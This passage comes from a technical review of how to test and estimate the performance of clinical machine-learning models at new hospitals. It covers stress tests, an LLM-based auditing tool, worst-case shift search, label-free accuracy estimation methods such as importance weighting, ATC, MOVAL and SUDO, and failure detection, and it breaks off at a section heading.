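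The threshold may also explain why the same model did so well on reliability. If few patients have a predicted risk near 50%, a small change to the inputs can't push many of them across that threshold. The ranking of patients also stayed almost the same, which is better evidence that the model was stable.

However, the test showed only that it was stable when random noise was added to the inputs or the patient's age was multiplied by 1.05 or 1.06. A hospital that reports glucose in different units could send the model a value of 10 instead of 180, and adding 10% noise doesn't test for a change that large. *RISED* describes the noise as a baseline and tells users to test the coding and unit changes they expect at their own sites.

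Nobody has checked these verdicts against later deployment. The models were never used on patients, the test patients came from the same datasets as the training patients, and the pass marks come from published conventions. The framework's list of limitations includes the lack of prospective validation. On the six real datasets, five models failed the threshold test and the sixth model's result was inconclusive. When almost every model fails, the verdicts can't help a hospital choose between them. To find out whether the verdicts predict anything, researchers would have to test a set of models before deployment and then compare how well the passing and failing models performed in use.

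### Letting a language model choose the changes

Testers can easily pick changes that are easy to program but unlikely at their hospital. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, let a language model make part of this choice. Their tool, ModelAuditor, asks the user how a hospital will use an image model. Two copies of the language model debate which performance measures and which of 22 alterations fit that use. The tool then runs the tests on a sample of images and writes a report. An audit takes up to ten minutes and costs about 50 cents.

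The tool was given a prize-winning melanoma classifier and told that rural clinics would use it with smartphone cameras. The tool tested changes in lighting and zoom, among others. Modest changes in brightness lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. According to the tool's report, the classifier would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half. The classifier missed 41% even on the unaltered images. This discrepancy is a reason to check the report's text against its numbers.

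Kuhn and Buettner then ran the classifier on Fitzpatrick17, a collection of less tidy photographs from other hospitals, and its AUROC fell by more than 15%. They conclude that the tool had anticipated the causes. The tool correctly predicted that AUROC would fall, but it did not forecast by how much. The new photographs also differed from the original ones in several ways at once, including lighting, framing, and hair or clothing in the picture, so the fall alone does not show which difference caused it. Comparing the classifier's sensitivity on darker and brighter photographs would have tested the lighting explanation directly.

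Retraining is a better test of whether an audit has found a model's real weakness. If it has, training the model on images altered in the way that exposed the weakness should improve its performance at a new hospital, and by more than training on a generic set of alterations does. The table shows results on data from hospitals that supplied no training images. ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ViT are standard neural network designs.

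| Task and network | Measure | No alterations | Generic alterations | ModelAuditor's alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ResNet-50 | Balanced accuracy | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| Tissue slides, VGG-19 | Balanced accuracy | 95.2% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | AUROC | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | AUROC | 0.787 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| Skin lesions, ViT | AUROC | 0.801 | 0.685 | 0.802 |

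On tissue slides, ResNet-50 lost about 12 points at the new hospital and regained about 8, which suggests that differences in staining and preparation were a large part of the problem. The chest X-ray results are much weaker evidence, because the generic alterations helped almost as much as ModelAuditor's. For skin lesions, the generic alterations often reduced performance, while ModelAuditor's did not.

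These datasets are also public and well known, so the language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had probably learned from papers that describe how their hospitals differ. It may choose less well for a hospital that nobody has written about. A user can switch to a newer model by changing one line of code, but the published results may not apply to that model.

### Taking an input away

Some models combine several kinds of data, and a hospital may not have all of them. *Loud or Silent?* (Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this situation. Its example is a model that uses an ultrasound scan and an electrocardiogram (ECG) to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. An ejection fraction of 40% or less indicates a common form of heart failure. Almost any clinic can record an ECG, but an ultrasound scan requires expensive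 equipment and trained staff.

The tester runs the finished model again with one input, such as the scan, blanked out. The hospital needs to know what the model it has bought will do when the scan is missing. Training a new model on ECGs alone would only show how good an ECG model can be.

Bui and colleagues then sort the new errors by whether anyone could notice them. Suppose a patient's true ejection fraction is 35%, and the full model estimates 36%. Without the scan, an estimate of 42% is only just on the wrong side of the line, so a cautious doctor might ask for a second look. They call this a loud failure. An estimate of 55% looks clearly normal, so they call it a silent failure. The tester chooses how far past the line an estimate must be to count as silent. Distance from the line is only a rough substitute for a measure of the model's confidence, as they acknowledge, but staff can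 see it during normal use.

They tested the method on artificial data in which they had made the scan more informative than the ECG. Removing the scan raised the average error by 5.5 points, while removing the ECG raised it by 1.8. The share of silent failures was nearly the same, at 31% and 32%. So the input that matters most for accuracy is not necessarily the one whose loss is hardest to notice. The researchers built the pattern into the data themselves, so the test shows that the software counts correctly but provides no evidence about real patients.

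They have also run the model on 245 real heart scans and matching ECGs from one American hospital.

| Inputs available | Average error in ejection fraction (points) | AUROC for 40% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and ECG | 10.3 | 0.766 |
| ECG only | 18.6 | 0.693 |
| Scan only | 15.1 | 0.750 |

Without the ECG, the average error rose by almost half while the AUROC hardly changed. The model apparently still ranked patients about as well but estimated the wrong level for many of them, which matters if doctors act on a fixed threshold of 40%. The paper does not report how many of the real errors were loud or silent, so the distinction in its title remains untested on patients.

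Blanking an input also doesn't reproduce the mix of patients the model would be used on where that input is unavailable. Every patient in the test had had both an ECG and an ultrasound scan, usually because a doctor had a reason to order the scan. The data contained 6,324 scans of patients who also had an ECG on file, but only 1,678 of those scans were within 24 hours of the ECG. A clinic without an ultrasound machine would use the model on many patients whom nobody would have sent for a scan, and the test can't show how well it works on them. How the input is blanked also matters. The researchers replaced the missing input with zeros, which the model had never been given in training. Another hospital's software might insert an average or an old result, and a tester should copy whatever it does.

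### Searching for the most harmful shift

In all these tests, a person chooses the change. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, instead use an algorithm to find the most harmful change of a given kind and size. The user chooses which variables may change (W) and which must keep their present distribution (Z). The algorithm then searches for the share *s* of patients on whom the model does worst, while keeping the distribution of Z the same among them as among all patients.

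In the following invented example, 1,000 patients are divided equally by age, and doctors order a blood test for 60% of each age group. The table shows how often the model is wrong.

| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 5% of 300 | 10% of 200 |
| 65 and over | 20% of 300 | 30% of 200 |

The overall error rate is 15.5%. If the algorithm may pick any 500 patients, it picks everyone aged 65 or over, and the error rate is 24%. This is a useful warning for a hospital with older patients, but it doesn't measure the effect of a change in testing habits. With age held fixed, the algorithm has to take 250 patients from each age group. It takes all 200 untested patients in each group and adds 50 tested ones. This sample resembles a hospital with the same age mix where doctors test 20% of patients instead of 60%, and its error rate is 18.5%.

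In symbols, the algorithm looks for a selection rule *h*, with values between 0 and 1, that maximises

E[*h*(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)] / *s*, subject to E[*h*(W, Z) | Z] = *s*

where μ is the model's expected error for patients with given values of W and Z. The condition keeps the ages fixed. It also limits the size of the shift, because no group can become more than 1/*s* times as common among patients with the same Z. In the example, *s* is one half, and the share of untested patients doubles from 40% to 80%.

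Real records contain too many combinations of values to fill in a table like this one. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. They fit it on some patients, use it to select other patients with the largest predicted errors, and correct the estimate using the errors the first model actually made. When they tested a real diagnostic model this way and let all the patients' features change, the search produced a sample whose ages were very different from the original patients', but the ages stayed the same when only decisions about ordering tests could change.

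AFISP, the method for finding badly served groups in health records, does a similar search without holding any variables fixed. Fixing some variables makes the result easier to turn into a forecast, because a hospital can compare its own testing rate with the rate in the worst case. But the result is a pessimistic limit rather than the expected loss.

The search has two further weaknesses. It uses the untested patients in the data to estimate what would happen if doctors tested fewer people, which works only if Z includes everything that affects both the decision to test and the outcome. If doctors at the old hospital test the patients who look ill, and looking ill isn't in the record, the untested patients at the new hospital would be sicker than those at the old one. The search also can't simulate situations that are absent from the data, though it can make a rare event common. Subbaswamy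 and colleagues warn that emergency department records can't show how a model will perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never happen in an emergency department.

### Editing images with generative models

People testing imaging models can simulate conditions missing from their data. Changes in brightness, blur and noise are simple to program because each applies one rule to the whole image. Removing a chest drain from an X-ray is harder because the software has to fill in what was behind it. Generative models, which produce realistic images, can attempt this. For the pneumothorax model that relied on drains, a tester could remove the drain from each image, leave the collapsed lung unchanged, and measure how far the predicted risk falls. Kuhn and Buettner cite an audit of medical image classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues that combined generative AI with physicians' expertise.

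The edit may also change something it wasn't meant to. If removing the drain also blurs the edge of the collapsed lung, the label may no longer be right, and the tester will blame the model for an error in the edit. A radiologist should therefore review a sample of edited images mixed with unedited ones, without knowing which are which. *CNS-Bench* tries to reduce this problem by keeping the layout of a picture stable while it gradually strengthens the change. It also includes a check like ModelAuditor's retraining test. A classifier trained on an equal mix of synthetic and real pictures did better on real pictures with altered conditions, and not significantly worse on ordinary ones. The pictures show everyday objects, though, and edits that are good enough for those may not be good enough for lung images.

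### Changes that nobody thought to test

The main objection to stress tests is that they cover only the changes their designers thought of. The Illinois group considered noise and filters, but most of its best classifier's loss in performance came from something else. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that their own catalogue has this limitation and say that hospitals still need to monitor the model in use.

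A test may not have to imitate the future exactly, because a model that does badly under many artificial changes may be fragile in general and so do badly under real ones too. Some evidence for this comes from models that label the parts of a street scene, such as road, cars and pedestrians. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared how these models performed on real photographs taken in snow, fog and other difficult conditions and on clear photographs altered by computer. Models that did well on average on one set also did well on the other.

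*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same strong agreement on average, but found only a weak correlation between performance on the real photographs and performance under artificial fog or brightness changes alone. So artificial changes may help a buyer pick the sturdier of two models, but they are a poor guide to which condition will cause problems. A correlation also doesn't show how much performance a model will lose, which a hospital needs to know.

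It is doubtful whether even the average carries over to medicine. In the EEG study, the AUROC averaged over all twelve simulated conditions is 0.91 for the fully supervised classifier and 0.76 for both the self-supervised and spectral models. At the second hospital, the fully supervised and self-supervised models both scored 0.72, and the spectral model scored 0.64. The average correctly put no model above the fully supervised one, but it didn't predict that the self-supervised model would catch up or that the spectral model would fall behind. One hospital isn't enough to show whether the average carries over, but forecasts in medicine need this kind of evidence, and the results from street scenes can't replace it.

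Testers can also find more changes to simulate by asking the new hospital what it does differently. They tend to alter only the inputs, but they can alter the labels too. To allow for underestimated blood loss, the haemorrhage models' developers could have raised the larger estimates by 20% and then by 40%, worked out again which patients had lost more than 1,000 millilitres, and scored the same predictions against the new labels. This would have given them a rough forecast of the models' performance at a hospital that measures blood loss, without using any of its records.

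## Estimating accuracy at a new hospital without outcome data

A hospital considering a model can usually supply its patients' inputs, such as scans, vital signs and laboratory results. Labels are harder to get, because a radiologist may have to read every scan again or the outcome may take weeks to appear. Label-free performance estimation is an attempt to predict the model's accuracy at the new hospital from that hospital's inputs and labelled data from a previous hospital.

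### Reweighting the old hospital's patients

Importance weighting, the classical method, counts some of the old hospital's patients more than others so that together they resemble the new hospital's. Suppose a model is right for 95% of younger patients and 75% of older ones, and 80% of the old hospital's patients are younger. Its accuracy there is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91. At the new hospital, 40% of patients are younger. If the model is as accurate within each age group as it was at the old hospital, its overall accuracy will be 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.83.

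Weighting individual patients gives the same answer. Each patient's weight is their age group's share of patients at the new hospital divided by its share at the old one, which is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a younger patient and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for an older one. Among 1,000 labelled patients at the old hospital, the model is right for 760 of the 800 younger patients and 150 of the 200 older ones. The weighted number of correct predictions is 760 × 0.5 + 150 × 3 = 830 out of 1,000.

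With more inputs than age, let *x* stand for all of a patient's inputs and L for the loss, which could be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The expected loss at the new hospital (the target) is the average loss for each *x*, multiplied by how common that *x* is there:

E_target[L] = Σ E[L | *x*] · p_target(*x*)
= Σ E[L | *x*] · (p_target(*x*) / p_source(*x*)) · p_source(*x*)
= E_source[(p_target(*x*) / p_source(*x*)) · L]

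The derivation uses one value of E[L | *x*] for both hospitals. That holds if the shift is a covariate shift.

With 50 inputs, there are too many combinations to count how common each one is, so analysts often train a second model to tell the two hospitals' patients apart. If this model is trained on equal numbers of patients from each hospital and gives a patient a probability *g* of coming from the new one, that patient's weight is *g*/(1 − *g*). An older patient in the example has *g* = 0.75, so the weight is again 3.

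Large weights make the estimate less precise. By a standard approximation, the 1,000 weighted patients give about as much information as 500 unweighted ones. If only 2% of the old hospital's patients were older, each of them would count 30 times, and the 1,000 would give about as much information as 55 unweighted patients. If the old hospital had no older patients at all, weighting could not correct for their absence.

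### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose accuracy in older patients at the new hospital is only 0.60, perhaps because doctors there treat them earlier and the model overestimates their risk. The true accuracy is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.74. Importance weighting still gives 0.83, because the weights depend only on the inputs, which haven't changed.

No method that uses only the inputs and the model's predictions can fix this. Suppose two new hospitals have patients with exactly the same inputs, so the model makes the same predictions at both, but its true accuracy is 0.83 at one and 0.74 at the other. Any such method must give both hospitals the same estimate, which will be off by at least 0.045 at one of them. The gap could be much wider, because a change in how outcomes are recorded can change many labels while every input stays the same, as when a maternity unit starts to measure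 blood loss instead of estimating it.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) calls estimating accuracy without outcome data ill-posed unless the analyst assumes that something has stayed the same. One such assumption is covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes but patients with the same inputs have the same risk of the outcome as before. Another is label shift, in which the outcome becomes more or less common but patients with the outcome look the same as before, and so do patients without it. A looser assumption, sparse joint shift, lets the outcome and a few inputs change together, as long as the other inputs keep their usual relationship to them.

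Two reasonable assumptions can lead to different estimates of accuracy from the same data. Version A of the ward score, which flags patients who breathe fast, flagged 80 of the 100 patients who needed intensive care and 90 of the other 900, so it flagged 17% of patients overall. Suppose it flags 24% at a new hospital.

Under covariate shift, a flagged patient still has a 47% chance of needing intensive care, and an unflagged patient has a 2.4% chance. Under label shift, the score still flags 80% of the patients who need intensive care and 10% of those who don't. Since it flags 24% of all patients at the new hospital, the share who need intensive care, π, satisfies 0.24 = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π), which gives π = 0.2.

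| Assumption | Patients who need intensive care | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 13% | 47% | 86% |
| Label shift | 20% | 67% | 80% |

The hospital can't tell from the flags alone which row is right. It might be able to tell from the share of its patients who went to intensive care last year, even if it can't link those transfers to individual predictions.

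### Working from summary statistics

A hospital that can't share patient records may still be willing to share a table with its patients' average age, the percentage who are women and the percentage who have diabetes. El-Hay and Yanover proposed a way to estimate a clinical model's performance from such a table. Their method reweights the old hospital's labelled patients until their averages match the new hospital's, and then scores the model on the reweighted patients.

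Many different sets of weights can produce the same averages. Amoukou and colleagues, who work on tabular data in general, choose the set closest to equal weights. Each patient's weight is then proportional to exp(ξ · Φ(*x*)), where Φ(*x*) lists the characteristics whose averages have to match and ξ is a list of numbers that the software adjusts until those averages match. If the new hospital reports only that 60% of its patients are older, the weights are 0.5 and 3, as before.

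The estimate can be badly wrong if the table leaves out something that affects accuracy. The model in the section on subgroups caught 90% of cases in young men and older women but 70% in older men and young women. With equal numbers of cases in all four groups, its sensitivity at the old hospital is 80%. The new hospital reports that half of its patients are women and half are older. Those figures match the old hospital's, so every weight stays at 1 and the estimate is 80%. But if all of the new hospital's older patients are women and all its younger patients are men, the true sensitivity is 90%. If the older patients are all men and the younger patients all women, it is 70%. A table of age by sex would have shown the difference.

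Amoukou and colleagues reduce this risk by matching more than averages. They divide each input and the model's predictions into ten bands and match the share of patients in each band. A hospital has to run the model to supply the shares for the predictions. Their errors were 30 to 70% smaller than those of earlier methods. However, they could calculate any statistic from the target records, whereas someone working from a hospital's published table can use only the statistics it contains. There may also be no weights that produce a match, for example if the new hospital's average patient age is 85 and the old hospital had nobody over 80.

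### Estimates from the model's confidence

A scan has no short list of inputs to reweight, so methods for images mostly use the model's output. For each image, a model that sorts images into diagnoses gives every diagnosis a probability, and the highest is its confidence. The simplest way to estimate accuracy at a new hospital is to average the model's confidence over that hospital's images, which will be about right if the model is well calibrated there.

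Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and there are two simple corrections that use labelled images from the old hospital. Difference of confidences measures how far average confidence exceeded accuracy at the old hospital and subtracts that amount at the new one. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) works in two steps:

1. At the old hospital, find the cutoff at which the share of images with higher confidence equals the model's accuracy.
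2. At the new hospital, report the share of images above that cutoff as the estimated accuracy.

Here is an invented example with ten images from each hospital.

| | Old hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (%) | 99, 98, 97, 95, 93, 90, 88, 85, 80, 75 | 98, 96, 93, 90, 86, 84, 80, 78, 70, 65 |
| Average confidence | 90% | 84% |
| Right predictions | 8 of 10 | Unknown |

Average confidence gives an estimate of 84% accuracy at the new hospital. It overestimated accuracy at the old hospital by 10 points, so difference of confidences subtracts 10 points and gives 74%. ATC uses a confidence cutoff of 82%, because eight of the old hospital's ten images are above it, matching the 80% accuracy there. Six of the new hospital's ten images are above the cutoff, so ATC gives 60%. The estimates differ this much partly because the samples are tiny, but also because the methods use the same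 numbers in different ways.

All three assume that a given level of confidence means much the same at both hospitals. A model that recognises a disease by a marking on one hospital's X-rays breaks this assumption, because at a hospital without the marking it could report "no disease" with high confidence for many patients. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the model's predictions with those of a second, more broadly trained model. In tests on ten collections of non-medical images, this method had the smallest average error, but that was still 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the next best method.

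### MOVAL's errors on medical images

A model's confidence can also be used to estimate its sensitivity and positive predictive value. In the table of ten ward patients in the first section, the predicted risks add up to 4.0, which is the number of patients expected to go to intensive care. The risks of the five patients above the 40% line add up to 3.2. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 3.2/4.0 = 80%, and the estimated positive predictive value is 3.2/5 = 64%. The true figures were 75% and 60%. The estimates are less reliable when the model is poorly calibrated. With the halved risks, the same calculation gives 42.5% for both measures, but the true sensitivity was 50% and the true positive predictive value was 100%.

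MOVAL, a tool built on this idea, fits a separate correction for each diagnosis. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that models tend to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones. A single correction for all diagnoses can get the average right while making the differences between them worse. MOVAL adjusts each correction until the estimated measure matches the true one on labelled images from the old hospital, then applies the corrections unchanged at the new hospital. The main version averages three estimates of this kind.

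The paper reports 6,572 test settings across six tasks, two with everyday photographs and four with medical images. Most of these are not separate tests of whether MOVAL works at a new hospital. In 3,731 of them, the researchers reran MOVAL with less labelled data, and in 596 they changed how the underlying model was trained. The other 2,245 are 449 conditions scored on five measures each. Of these conditions, 190 used everyday photographs with artificial damage, 231 used medical scans altered by computer, and only 28 involved a real change of hospital, scanner or image collection.

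The table shows the average error in those 28 conditions, in percentage points. The Dice score measures how well the model's outline of an organ or lesion overlaps with an expert's, and a perfect match scores 100.

| Task | Measure | Average confidence | ATC | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 7 collections | Accuracy | 20.8 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Skin lesions, 7 collections | Sensitivity | 44.4 | 24.9 | 23.0 |
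| Skin lesions, 7 collections | AUROC | 20.2 | – | 14.7 |
| Heart MRI, 4 sites | Dice | 15.9 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Prostate MRI, 5 sites | Dice | 18.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions on MRI, 12 scanners | Dice | 51.8 | 40.5 | 25.5 |

For the heart and the prostate, MOVAL's estimates are good enough to act on. For skin lesions, the estimate of overall accuracy is useful, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the model detects cancer when two-thirds of the training images show harmless moles. With an error of 23 points in sensitivity, a clinic would not know whether the model catches most melanomas or half of them. The AUROC error of 0.147 could hide a drop as large as the first Epic sepsis model's, from 0.76 to 0.63.

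The brain results repeat a pattern from the EEG study in the previous section. MOVAL's estimates of the Dice score were off by an average of 2.1 points on scans altered by computer, but by 25.5 points on scans from 12 other scanners. A hospital that had judged MOVAL by the simulated changes would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed MOVAL to handle differences in how hospitals acquire images. For best results, they ask users to check that the patients are similar and that experts at both hospitals label images in the same way. MOVAL therefore complements importance weighting, which handles a change of patients but not a change in how the same scan looks. Hospitals often differ in both. When several confidence scores give very different estimates, the researchers treat this as a sign of a more serious shift and recommend a manual review or more labels.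 They also chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, and a hospital with a new task would have to choose without knowing which combination works best.

### Choosing between models with SUDO

A hospital with several models to choose from may only need to know which is best. SUDO, a method developed by Kiyasseh and colleagues, can help with this. It rests on the idea that a good model separates patients with a disease from those without, so the patients to whom it gives similar probabilities should mostly belong to one class. SUDO tests this without labels from the new hospital:

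1. Sort the new hospital's images into bins by the model's predicted probability.
2. Label every image in one bin "healthy" for the time being, add an equal number of images from the old hospital that really show the disease, and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Measure its AUROC on other labelled images from the old hospital.
3. Do the same with every image in the bin labelled "diseased" and really healthy images from the old hospital added.
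4. Subtract the second AUROC from the first.

If the bin contains only healthy patients, the first classifier was trained on correct labels and should reach an AUROC of perhaps 0.85. The second was trained to distinguish healthy patients from other healthy patients, so it should score about 0.5, making the difference 0.35. A bin of only diseased patients gives a large negative difference, and an even mixture gives a difference near 0. SUDO combines the sizes of these differences into one score, and a higher score suggests a better model.

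This assumes that the disease looks similar at both hospitals. Each classifier also learns from a set of images that is half from the new hospital and half from the old one. If the two hospitals' images differ a lot, the classifier may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) used SUDO to rank six chest X-ray models by how well they would detect pneumonia in PadChest, a Spanish collection. They compared this ranking with the models' true ranking, and did the same for a simple alternative, ranking the models by their AUROC on labelled images from the old hospital. In one version of the test, they trained a small extra network on top of each model with the old hospital's labels, and in the other they used the models without further training.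 The table gives each method's rank correlation with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect.

| Old data | Extra training: SUDO | Extra training: old AUROC | No training: SUDO | No training: old AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.714 | 0.943 |
| NIH | 0.943 | 0.829 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| CheXpert | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.886 |

With six models, a correlation of 0.943 means that two models next to each other in the ranking have swapped places. SUDO did well, but the simple alternative was better in three of the six comparisons, worse in two and equal in one. SUDO did better than the alternative when there were few labelled images to test on. With 50 images from CheXpert, its average correlation was 0.880, compared with 0.706 for the alternative.

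That advantage may be smaller in practice. Larrea and colleagues reduced only the images used for testing and kept all the labelled training images, about 30,000 for MIMIC-CXR. Anyone with that many labels could set more of them aside for testing. Before running SUDO, they also adjusted the share of pneumonia cases in the Spanish images to match the old data. They describe this as an experimental control that the method doesn't require. But a hospital without labels couldn't make this adjustment, and SUDO might rank the models less well without it. The study covers one disease and one target collection. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best of the six models is good enough to use.

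### Outcomes known only for patients whom doctors tested

The methods described so far need reliable labels from the old hospital, but often only some patients have them. For example, a hospital can only tell whether a patient had high troponin, a marker of heart damage, if a doctor ordered the test. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

It can distort an estimate severely. In the age example, suppose that doctors at the old hospital tested half of the 800 younger patients and a tenth of the 200 older ones. There are labels for 400 younger patients, of whom the model is right about 380, and for 20 older ones, of whom it is right about 15. Its accuracy among tested patients is 395/420, or 94%. Applying only the age weights of 0.5 and 3 gives 90%. To recover the correct 83%, the analyst also has to divide each weight by the patient's chance of being tested. A younger patient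 then counts 0.5/0.5 = 1 time and an older one 3/0.1 = 30 times. In symbols,

E_target[L] = E_source[(p_target(*x*) / p_source(*x*)) · (D / π(*x*)) · L]

where D is 1 for a tested patient and 0 for anyone else, and π(*x*) is the chance that doctors test a patient with inputs *x*. The estimate now depends heavily on 20 people. If the model had been right about 14 of the older patients instead of 15, the answer would have been 80%.

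In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) develop a steadier version. They train another model on the tested patients to predict the size of the clinical model's error from a patient's inputs, and average its predictions over the new hospital's patients. They use the weighted labels only to correct that average, so a few heavily weighted patients have less influence.

Ulichney and Coston tested their method on intensive-care records from the eICU database, which covers more than 200,000 admissions in the United States. One hospital served as the old hospital, and three others with a different mix of ages or ethnicities served as the new ones. The patients were real, but Ulichney and Coston first simulated their outcomes and the doctors' testing decisions so that the true accuracy would be known. Their method had the least bias at all three new hospitals. A method that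 corrected only for the change in patients became less accurate as testing depended more on patients' characteristics. The methods were harder to tell apart by total error, and at one hospital the uncertainty was too large to tell which was best.

The researchers then used real test results for four conditions, including high troponin and low blood oxygen. At two hospitals, their method predicted much larger errors for BNP, a marker of heart strain, than the unadjusted figure from the original hospital. Nobody can tell which estimate was closer to the true error, because the untested patients have no results.

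The method relies on two assumptions that the data can't confirm. One is covariate shift. The other, which the search for the most harmful shift also makes, is that doctors' decisions to test don't depend on signs of illness missing from the record. In simulations that broke either assumption, every method became more biased as the violation grew.

### Data faults that look like new patients

Importance weighting can also go wrong when a technical fault changes the inputs. Suppose the ward score treats missing blood results as normal, and a new hospital's laboratory system stops sending results for half the patients. The patients now look healthier in the data, but many are as ill as before. Importance weighting would give more weight to the old hospital's patients with normal blood results, so the accuracy estimate would reflect how well the model did for them.

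The best evidence on the size of this problem comes from outside medicine. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. The study simulated a real change in behaviour, with more inactive customers, and a data fault that set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero. It estimated the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average error of three estimates.

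| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport makes the opposite assumption to importance weighting, that the people and their outcomes are unchanged and only the way their data were recorded differs. Each method did well when its assumption was true and worse than making no adjustment when it was false. When both the people and the recording changed, making no adjustment worked best, possibly because the effects of the two changes on the F1 score partly cancelled out.

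Leest and colleagues recommend finding out which data feeds have broken, reproducing the fault in old labelled data, and separately accounting for the change in population. For the ward score, a hospital could check the laboratory's logs to see what share of results is missing, then delete the same share from the old hospital's records, as in a stress test. It could then weight the altered records to match its own patients, using only inputs that the fault did not affect. It is unknown whether this works as well with clinical data.

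### When a small labelled sample is better

A small random sample of labelled local patients is enough to estimate accuracy without these assumptions about what stayed the same, and the estimate's error shrinks as the sample grows. Adding more unlabelled patients can't remove an error caused by a false assumption.

A small random sample of labelled cases can match the accuracy of label-free estimates. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the average error of an estimate from *n* random patients is about 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*). About 15 labelled skin lesions would therefore match ATC's average error of 8.3 points, and about 70 would match MOVAL's 3.9. For sensitivity, four labelled cases of a diagnosis would give a smaller average error than MOVAL's 23 points, whatever the true sensitivity. Four cases are far too few to judge a model by, so a hospital should rely very little on the label-free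 sensitivity estimate.

For many risk scores, the hospital's records already contain the labels, such as which of last year's patients went to intensive care. A labelled sample is also the better choice whenever the new hospital may define the outcome or treat patients differently, because no label-free method can detect how those differences affect accuracy. A later section covers how to carry out local checks.

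Label-free estimates are more useful when labels are slow or expensive to obtain and the outcome is rare, since a random sample then contains few cases. A developer with 50 possible sites could also use these methods to decide which sites to examine first. The methods are better justified when the only known change is a different scanner.

A hospital can also combine the two approaches. In the age example, the forecast of 0.83 depends mostly on the older patients, who make up 60% of the new hospital's patients but only 20% of the old one's. The new hospital could therefore label 50 of its older patients first. If the model is right about 30 of them, the 95% interval for its accuracy in this group is about 46% to 72%, which excludes the 75% accuracy measured at the old hospital. The revised overall estimate is 0.74, provided that the model is still right for 95% of the younger patients.

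## Flagging single predictions that are likely to be wrong

An estimate that a model is right for 74% of a hospital's patients doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. Failure detection tries to find them by scoring each prediction on how likely it is to be wrong. Staff can then use the predictions with low scores and judge the other cases themselves, which researchers call selective prediction.

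### What deferring cases can gain

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and radiologists have time to reread 200 of them. The benefit depends on how many of the model's errors are among those 200.

| How the 200 scans are chosen | Errors in all 1,000 | Errors among the 200 | Error rate in the other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 20 | 10% |
| By a good flag | 100 | 60 | 5% |
| By the same flag, weakened by a shift | 100 | 25 | 9.4% |
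| By a perfect flag, where the model does worse | 300 | 200 | 12.5% |

The good flag halves the error rate. If a shift weakens it so that it catches only 25 errors, the radiologists do the same amount of work for almost no protection. The model may also make more errors at a new hospital. With 300 errors, even if every reread caught one, the error rate would still be higher than the first hospital's was with no flag.

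Coverage is the share of cases that staff leave to the model, and risk is the error rate among those cases. The good flag has a coverage of 80% and a risk of 5%. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold, and the area under it (AURC) is an average error rate, so lower is better. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out that a more accurate model gets a lower AURC even if its flag is no better. Researchers judge the flag alone by its AUROC for error detection, which is the chance that a random correct prediction has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. A hospital also needs the risk-coverage curve, because its patients are exposed to the errors that the flag misses.

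### Four kinds of score

- **The model's own confidence** is the probability it gives to its chosen diagnosis. It costs nothing extra.
- **Disagreement** requires several predictions for the same patient. They can come from models trained separately (an ensemble) or from one model run repeatedly with random parts switched off (dropout), as in the Illinois EEG study. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) describes another version, which replaces image statistics inside the network with those of other scans and puts the cases whose tumour outlines change most first in line for review.
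- **Distance from the training data** compares the network's internal numbers for a new image with those for the training images.
- **A second model** learns from past cases to predict the first model's errors.

The last three take more work, so they need to do better than plain confidence to be worth using.

### Elaborate scores against plain confidence

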